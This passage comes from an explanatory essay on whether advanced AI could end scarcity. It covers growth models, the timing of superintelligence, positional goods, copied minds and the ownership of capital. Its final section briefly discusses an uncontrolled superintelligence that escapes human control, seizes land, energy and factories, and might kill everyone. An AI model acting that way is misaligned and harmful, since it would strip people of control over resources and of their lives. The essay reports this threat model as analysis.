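Drexler replies that the prospect of abundance makes racing less attractive. He assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a country has half of the world's wealth, and total wealth could grow a thousandfold. Keeping its half would raise its satisfaction by ln 1,000, or 6.9. Seizing 90 per cent would add only another 0.6. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of it ruining the expansion, and leaving the country at today's wealth, were below about 8 per cent. But governments also race because they fear attack, and Drexler concedes that abundance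 alone would not remove that fear. He thinks countries would also need strong defences and ways to check on one another.

### RAND's two worlds

An economist at RAND has tried to measure what people would give up by keeping AI as a tool. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α),

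where K is equipment, L is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology and α is 0.35. In Agent World, AI agents work alongside people:

Y = K^α (A(L + ωM))^(1−α).

Here M is the number of agents, and ω is how many human workers each can replace, between one and ten. If ω is one and there are nine agents for every human worker, the workforce is effectively ten times as large. Output then rises to about 4.5 times its former level (10^0.65), and rises further once the economy has built more equipment for the agents to use.

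In both worlds, researchers improve technology, but new ideas get harder to find. AI tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. Agents can do research by themselves, and companies can create more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers. The last column of the table shows when output would have risen tenfold, roughly what affluence for all requires, if his growth rates continued.

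| World | Growth per year | Years to tenfold output |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 129 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 116 |
| Agent World, median | 4.6% | 51 |
| Agent World, mean | 5.8% | 41 |

On these figures, tools would bring affluence 65 to 75 years later than agents. The gap in the model is probably larger, because in many runs growth in Agent World is still speeding up in 2045. By then, Agent World produces on average 3.55 times as much as Tool World. In about 2 per cent of runs, Agent World produces slightly less, because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

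Even Agent World grows far more slowly than Binder's automated economy, partly because it invests less. It puts 20 to 30 per cent of output into equipment and at most another 10 per cent into computing, while the households in Binder's model reinvest a little over half of output.

The low figure for Tool World follows almost directly from Sytsma's assumptions. He assumes that tools help only researchers, so a builder or nurse gains nothing until research has produced a better method. He also assumes that tools never replace workers, whereas Aguirre expects them to displace a great many, and that even the best tools less than double a researcher's output. The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's trial of Claude Fable 5 suggests that the top of Sytsma's range may be too low, at least for well-defined tasks. His result is therefore a reasonable estimate for AI that only advises scientists, but an underestimate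 for tools in Aguirre's broader sense. If tools raised growth to 4 or 5 per cent a year, output would rise tenfold in 47 to 59 years.

Agent World is too optimistic in other ways. Sytsma assumes that developers have made autonomous AI safe, that agents can replace people perfectly, and that society adjusts without unrest or mass unemployment. He calculates that Tool World's extra safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk, to make up for its slower growth up to 2045. He calls this a fairly low bar, given that the danger might be human extinction. But he finds that getting self-copying agents a year earlier would typically be worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, so companies and governments would have a strong reason not to wait.

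### The case for more capable AI

The heads of the leading AI companies tie abundance to systems well beyond Aguirre's limits. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Amodei thought AI this powerful might be one or two years away.

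Amodei bases the estimate on how biology has advanced. By his rough count, researchers make about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering cells, and these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. A small number of people make most of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing method. Amodei concludes that many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, but he doubts they could reach a hundred times, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

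Amodei envisions an AI that would choose experiments and then run them with laboratory robots or tell people what to do, and he explicitly rejects the idea of AI as merely a tool for analysing data. Aguirre would leave the choice of experiments to human scientists. If a shortage of good ideas is holding biology back, Amodei's approach should be much faster. Yet the best example so far, AlphaFold, supports Aguirre. It predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, and Amodei himself describes it as a narrow tool.

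AlphaFold came from Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis shared that prize. The company has a much broader mission, which Aguirre quotes as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

Sam Altman of OpenAI is more concerned with material goods. He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He suggests that the first million humanoid robots could run mines, lorries and factories and make more robots. Altman wants companies to make superintelligence safe, then cheap and widely available. But Binder calculated the same industrial explosion, with robots building robots, for human-level AI, so this part of Altman's argument does not show that abundance needs superintelligence.

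Whether it does depends on what people want and why they don't already have it.

| Good | What is mainly lacking | Could tools provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough food for everyone | Political agreement, and income for the poor | Yes, and it needs no new AI |
| Good housing | Labour, materials and permits | Yes, if machines can do most of the building |
| Clean energy | Equipment, labour and permits | Yes, with existing solar and nuclear technology |
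| Cures for diseases | Knowledge, then time for trials | Many of them, but probably more slowly |
| Slower ageing | Knowledge, then trials that could take decades | Uncertain |

The case for superintelligence is strongest in the last two rows. Even there, trials would take time, though very effective drugs need smaller ones. Amodei notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

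More intelligence helps least where people disagree. Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can cure diseases, because corruption and weak institutions are human problems. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. A superintelligence might design a better plan for sharing food, but voters and governments would still have to accept the plan unless the superintelligence governed in their place.

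### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time, similar to how living cells assemble proteins. Because such machines could also copy themselves, their products might eventually cost little more than the raw materials and energy. This abundance would come from better manufacturing, so in principle it could arrive without superintelligence.

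The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's molecular assemblers could not work. He said an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but there is no room for them at that scale, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines would not need fingers because they would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

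Drexler says that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the physical principles of molecular manufacturing in 2006 and called for a research programme. The committee's report was more cautious, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast such machines would work or how many errors they would make. Nobody has built one since, and Drexler now looks to AI to speed up the research. Molecular manufacturing is therefore now more a possible result of advanced AI than an alternative to it.

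The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that superintelligence should still come before molecular manufacturing. Molecular manufacturing could produce terrible weapons, and surviving it would not make superintelligence safe, whereas a safe superintelligence could protect people from those weapons. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent from molecular manufacturing and 20 per cent from superintelligence. If manufacturing comes first, humanity survives both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the probability is 80 per cent.

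The result changes if the extra time makes AI safer. In this example, developing manufacturing first is better if the delay cuts the risk of superintelligence from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent. The argument also applies only to dangerous inventions. Robots and solar panels that provide houses and electricity add much less risk, so the argument gives little reason to delay that kind of abundance.

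### When to build superintelligence

People alive today have a separate reason to hurry. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, points out that they are likely to die within a century and that advanced technology might save them. Bostrom (2026) develops this idea in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

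In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 per cent.

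People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m0 the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 the rate after it. Expected life-years are highest after a wait of

t = (1/r) ln(p(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)).

If the result is negative, the best time is now. The table applies the formula to a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. Its first row uses Bostrom's death rate, and the second and last rows show what might happen if AI tools improved medicine first.

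| Deaths per year before superintelligence | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 8 months | 9 years |
| 1.25% (half of that) | 7 years | 15 years |
| 0.76% (today's actual world rate) | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.25% (a tenth of Bostrom's assumption) | 24 years | 32 years |

The third row shows a weakness in the model. Bostrom chose 2.5 per cent because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives people 40 more years on average. But that rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so a short delay causes fewer deaths than the model implies. Eleven years is slightly too long, because the death rate will rise as these people age, but it is much closer than eight months.

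Bostrom also tries more complicated versions. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system, and to slow within a few years. So he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly planned pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

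The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this position abhorrent in present circumstances. Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* takes nearly the opposite view of timing from Bostrom, arguing that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still get to enjoy it. That is true if the wait is short, but during a 20-year wait well over a billion people would die, though not all of them from causes that superintelligence could have prevented.

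One reader of Bostrom's paper called its comparison a false choice, because it seemed to offer only a superintelligence that solves nearly every problem or a world that never becomes wiser or more capable. The reader argued that people could get very large benefits from AI that is neither fully autonomous nor fully general. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* proposes starting with existing technology, including today's language models, to correct weaknesses in human reasoning one at a time. Better judgement would also make people less likely to take a reckless gamble on superintelligence.

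This is a fair criticism of the simple version of the argument, which assumes that without superintelligence everyone will die at the usual age, but it is less fair to the rest of the paper. Bostrom agrees that if less advanced AI produced effective treatments for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years, and that even a firm prospect of such treatments would justify some delay. But he doubts that they would come soon, since new medicines need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. He adds that AI just short of AGI might raise death rates by making biological weapons easier to produce.

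## Could superintelligence arrive and scarcity remain?

A superintelligence that can design almost anything might still leave some things scarce and some people poor. No technology can increase the supply of certain goods. The number of people or minds who need a share may grow as fast as output, and the owners of the machines may keep what the machines make. In his case for superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that everyone will share the benefits if its arrival goes well.

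### Goods in fixed supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Writers often use it for status goods such as rank. The philosopher Tyssedal argues in *What is a positional good?* (2025) that Hirsch used it more broadly, for scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without lowering their quality, at least in the short or medium term.

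Supply can be fixed for different reasons. Nobody can paint another Vermeer, and a status symbol stops working when everyone owns one. A tourist may want an undiscovered beach for reasons other than status, but the beach is no longer undiscovered once enough people find it.

Raising everyone's income doesn't help more people get such goods. Suppose 1,000 families want the 100 houses in a village that have a sea view. If every family's income rises tenfold, the same 100 families can still outbid the rest, and the houses cost more. Competition for such goods can also waste effort. Hirsch's example was leadership jobs, for which candidates spend more and more years in education although the number of jobs hardly changes.

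Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that this definition is far too broad. Places at Harvard are limited, but Lee finds it unclear what the positional good is when college education in general expands. The answer, on Tyssedal's reading of Hirsch, is that attractive jobs are the good in fixed supply, and education is only a means of getting them.

Tyssedal applies the idea to AI in *The Mirage of Abundance*, a forthcoming paper listed on PhilPeople. Tyssedal argues that powerful AI cannot end scarcity, and so cannot bring social harmony that way. Conflicts of interest would persist, and with them the incentive to misuse AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more hopeful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggesting that scarcity might largely cease to cause conflict between countries. Both papers could be partly right, since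 countries that no longer fought over oil might still fight over territory or rank.

The best reply to Tyssedal is that technology can increase the supply of many of these goods, which include pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. Robots could build new cities and restore forests, though they could not give everyone high status. They might also do the work of servants. The economist Roy Harrod, whose work Hirsch drew on, thought in 1958 that most people could never have a mansion because a mansion needs so many servants.

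There is also enough land to house everyone well. Two billion household plots of a tenth of a hectare each would cover about 1.3 per cent of the world's land. The best locations would still be scarce. Goods in fixed supply therefore rule out full abundance, but they do not affect sufficiency, and they remove only a small part of affluence for all, such as the house on the beach.

Other people's time is also limited. People can't, on average, receive more hours of human service than they give. If everyone gave ten hours a week, everyone could have ten hours a week with a human tutor or nurse, but not a full-time human staff.

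The attention of a particular person is scarcer still. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more for a print made by a human than for one made by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers had valued a connection with the artist, though he wants much more research.

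AI might make even particular people less scarce. *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* considers AI simulations of real people, which could let a popular teacher take a million pupils at once. If the art-print result holds more widely, pupils would value the simulation less than the teacher, though they might learn just as much from it.

### Would money survive?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once predicted that money would become obsolete after the singularity, because technology could make huge quantities of everything. Hibbard (2012), in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, replied that at least three things would keep their economic value:

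- Intelligent matter. If people could become more intelligent by adding to their brains, some would want to add more without limit, so any finite supply would be too small.
- Influence over public policy. Money helps people get the laws they want, and a society with superintelligent machines would have important laws to argue about.
- Land on Earth. Even if engineers built an enormous artificial world in space, its area would be finite.

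Elon Musk made a forecast similar to Goertzel's at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, saying that money would stop being relevant at some point if AI and robots kept improving. He added that electricity and mass would still be limited. That concession weakens the forecast, because people would still need to decide who gets the electricity, and they usually do that with prices.

The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* makes a similar point about time, using skilled surgeons, trial lawyers and performers as examples. Performers are the best example because an audience may want to see a particular singer in person, whereas patients mostly want a successful operation, which a superintelligent robot could presumably provide.

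Hibbard seems to be right that money would survive, but that doesn't mean anyone would be poor. People already get air for free while paying a lot for a sea view. If food, clothes and ordinary houses became as cheap as air, people could still use money to buy land and paintings while everyone had enough to live on.

### More minds to share the output

Robin Hanson's model of copied minds shows how total output could soar while wages collapse. In his IEEE Spectrum article, engineers scan a human brain in enough detail to record the type and position of every part of each neuron. They then run a model of the brain on a computer, and it behaves as the original person would. The argument has four main premises:

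- The copies can do nearly all the work that people do.
- Copying is cheap. The first machine might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth might cost only thousands.
- Training is cheap too, because employers can train a few copies intensively and then duplicate the best.
- Nobody effectively limits the number of copies. Hanson thinks a limit would need draconian enforcement all over the world, since the profits would otherwise create a black market.

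Hanson compares human work to land and the work that machines do best to a rising sea. Each rise puts some people out of work but makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and until now the second effect has usually been larger. Copied minds would be about as good as people at almost everything, so a small fall in their cost could let them take over most human work at once.

Suppose a job pays $60,000 a year and a copy of a digital worker costs $6,000 a year to run, including its hardware. The copy's owner earns a profit of $54,000 a year, so people make more copies. These compete for jobs and push wages down. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage falls to $6,000, and if computing gets cheaper, the wage falls further.

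The table quantifies this with the formula from RAND's Tool World, in which output rises with the 0.65th power of the workforce. Land and equipment stay fixed.

| Yearly cost of running a copy | Workforce multiplied by | Output multiplied by | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies yet | 1 | 1 | $60,000 |
| $6,000 | 720 | 72 | $6,000 |
| $600 | 520,000 | 5,200 | $600 |

In the second row, the economy produces 72 times as much as before and each worker earns a tenth as much. The owners of land and equipment receive 35 per cent of output in every row, so their income grows with output. If they built more equipment, output would rise further, but wages would not, because any rise in wages would lead to more copying. The last row implies about two quadrillion workers, and a shortage of energy would probably stop growth before that point.

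Whether this counts as scarcity depends on whether the copies have feelings. If they don't, their low wage is simply the cost of the electricity needed to run them. Hanson thinks they could be conscious and have wills of their own. In that case, nearly everyone in this economy would be working for bare subsistence, and population growth would have kept it from reaching even the lowest threshold. The model doesn't require superintelligence, so the same thing could happen after AGI.

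Humans who owned property could escape this poverty, but they might have to live elsewhere. Hanson imagines copies in bodies a few millimetres tall, many billions of whom would fit in the volume of a skyscraper and pay rents most humans could not afford.

The premise about limits is the easiest to doubt. Governments already restrict many profitable activities, and a superintelligence that monitored the world's computers might enforce a limit on copying better than any police force. But competition between countries would make such a limit hard to maintain, as it would a ban on robots.

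Ordinary human population growth is much less of a threat. Even at 3 per cent a year, a population takes 23 years to double, while Binder's automated economy doubles every year or two. But Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a person have thousands or even millions of children. If the state paid every child an income, somebody would have to restrict the number of children.

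Wants may also grow with output. In Patel's interview, Trammell imagines a Mongolian economist long ago predicting how machines will change spending. The economist might expect people to get all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this to continue, and suggests that some people will never have enough because they want to explore the universe or enlarge their minds.

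New wants would prevent full abundance, but society could still reach both lower thresholds. Affluence for all means that everyone lives as a wealthy American does today, and that standard does not rise when people want more, though they might still feel poor.

### Who would own the machines?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or redistribution interrupt it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

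So far, the need for workers has limited this kind of inequality. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. Owners of capital have therefore received a fairly steady 20 to 40 per cent of income in developed countries. If robots could use the hammers, extra hammers would stay useful however many there were, and the owners' share of income would approach 100 per cent.

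Wages might fall in absolute terms too, because employers would not pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same work. If Binder's $30,000 robot body ran day and night for five years, it would cost about 70 cents an hour, not counting computing, power and repairs. People competing with such robots could not earn a living.

Workers might do better in jobs where customers want a human. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) describes how Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Patel doubts that such work can remain a large part of the economy, because wages spent on machine-made goods leave the human economy and there is no reason for that money to come back as spending on human services. But even as a shrinking share of the economy, such work could still pay well if the economy grows fast,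 as long as rich people still want human company.

If wages did disappear, people would have only what they already owned and whatever others gave them, according to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, summarised by Astral Codex Ten. Nobody could get rich by working or starting a company, because AI would do both better. Nor could people get rich by investing better than others, because everyone could get similar advice. The economy might grow enormously, but the distribution of wealth would stay roughly as it was when AI replaced human workers.

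That distribution is very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell gives these figures for the United States:

| What people receive or own | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | well over 0.9 |

The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, American income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Actual income inequality would probably be greater, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and robots would not make an ordinary house more productive. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or are in debt.

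Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose one family has $1 million, another has $10,000, and both earn 60 per cent a year on their wealth in a booming economy. The first reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the second reinvests half. After ten years, the first is about 540 times as rich as the second, up from 100 times, but the second family's wealth has also grown to about $138,000. Anyone who starts with some wealth can therefore become affluent despite extreme inequality, while a family with nothing to invest would still have nothing.

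Poor countries could be in the same position. They have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and Trammell expects the catching up to stop when workers are no longer needed. Each country's income relative to others would then depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. Natural resources would help a few countries, but these resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of them.

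### Oil states and small shares

Binder warns that if robots do the work and the fighting, "every state" could become "a petrostate", a country that lives on oil. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A ruler with oil wells needs citizens much less and can often ignore them.

Norway also gets part of its income from oil, and its people are among the best provided for in the world. No Set Gauge's best case is a richer, more unequal and completely static version of Norway. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has before automation may matter a lot. Trammell also thinks democracy could survive if people deliberately maintained it, just as they started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit.

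Hanson gives the usual reply to fears about ownership, which is that a small share of a vast output would be enough. The table shows the share of world output needed to give everyone today's world average, or ten times that average, if the population stays constant. The first level is roughly a generous version of sufficiency, and the second is Binder's minimum for affluence for all.

| World output, compared with today | Share needed for today's average | Share needed for ten times today's average |
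|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 100% |
| 100 times | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1% |

The reply is much stronger for sufficiency than for affluence. If output rose tenfold, a 10 percent tax could provide enough for everyone, but affluence for all would require complete equality. Output would have to reach at least a hundred times today's level before affluence for all became cheap to provide. If energy use rose in proportion, waste heat alone would warm the planet by one or two degrees.

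Even if ending poverty costs little, people may not choose to pay for it. Sahoo and colleagues found that the world could already end most extreme poverty cheaply, yet it continues. As the economy grows, though, fewer people have to agree to pay. Today the cost is about $318 billion a year, more than any individual could pay for long. If output and fortunes grew a hundredfold and the price of necessities stayed the same, someone who has $100 billion now would have $10 trillion, and could cover the whole cost with 3.2 per cent of it a year. But those prices might rise, since machines could outbid people for land and energy.

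Taxing the owners would be more reliable than relying on charity. Trammell favours a steep tax on capital and thinks it would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. It would be harder to collect, because robot factories can go almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take a year or less. An effective tax would therefore need international agreement.

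Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Trammell considers a tax on natural resources too small to prevent extreme inequality, since it could raise at most about 5 per cent of income. That would still provide sufficiency, because at a hundred times today's output, 5 per cent shared equally worldwide would give everyone five times today's average income. But the countries that own the resources would have to share them, which countries have rarely done.

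Imas worries that if people lived on government payments, the next government could stop the payments. He prefers giving everyone shares in companies, which would be their own property, but the government would have to choose the right companies. Someone who received shares in a leading AI company might lose everything if a robotics company overtook it.

Ownership could thus keep people who own nothing from reaching any threshold, including sufficiency, even if the world produced more than enough. Binder agrees that the main constraints will be political.

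### An AI that people do not control

All these arguments assume that at least some people decide what the machines produce. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China could lead both to neglect safety until humanity lost control of a superintelligence. Such an AI might use land, energy and factories for its own purposes, which would keep people from reaching any of the three thresholds. If it killed everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, no one would be left to benefit from abundance.

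Hanson is less worried about a war with robots. He observes that wars are usually between separate nations or ethnic groups, and that short and tall people, who live and trade together, do not murder one another. Robots that were part of the same economy would probably leave humans alone too. But people trade partly because each has something the other needs. A superintelligence that could do everything better and more cheaply would need little from people except their land and resources, so it would need some other reason to respect their property.
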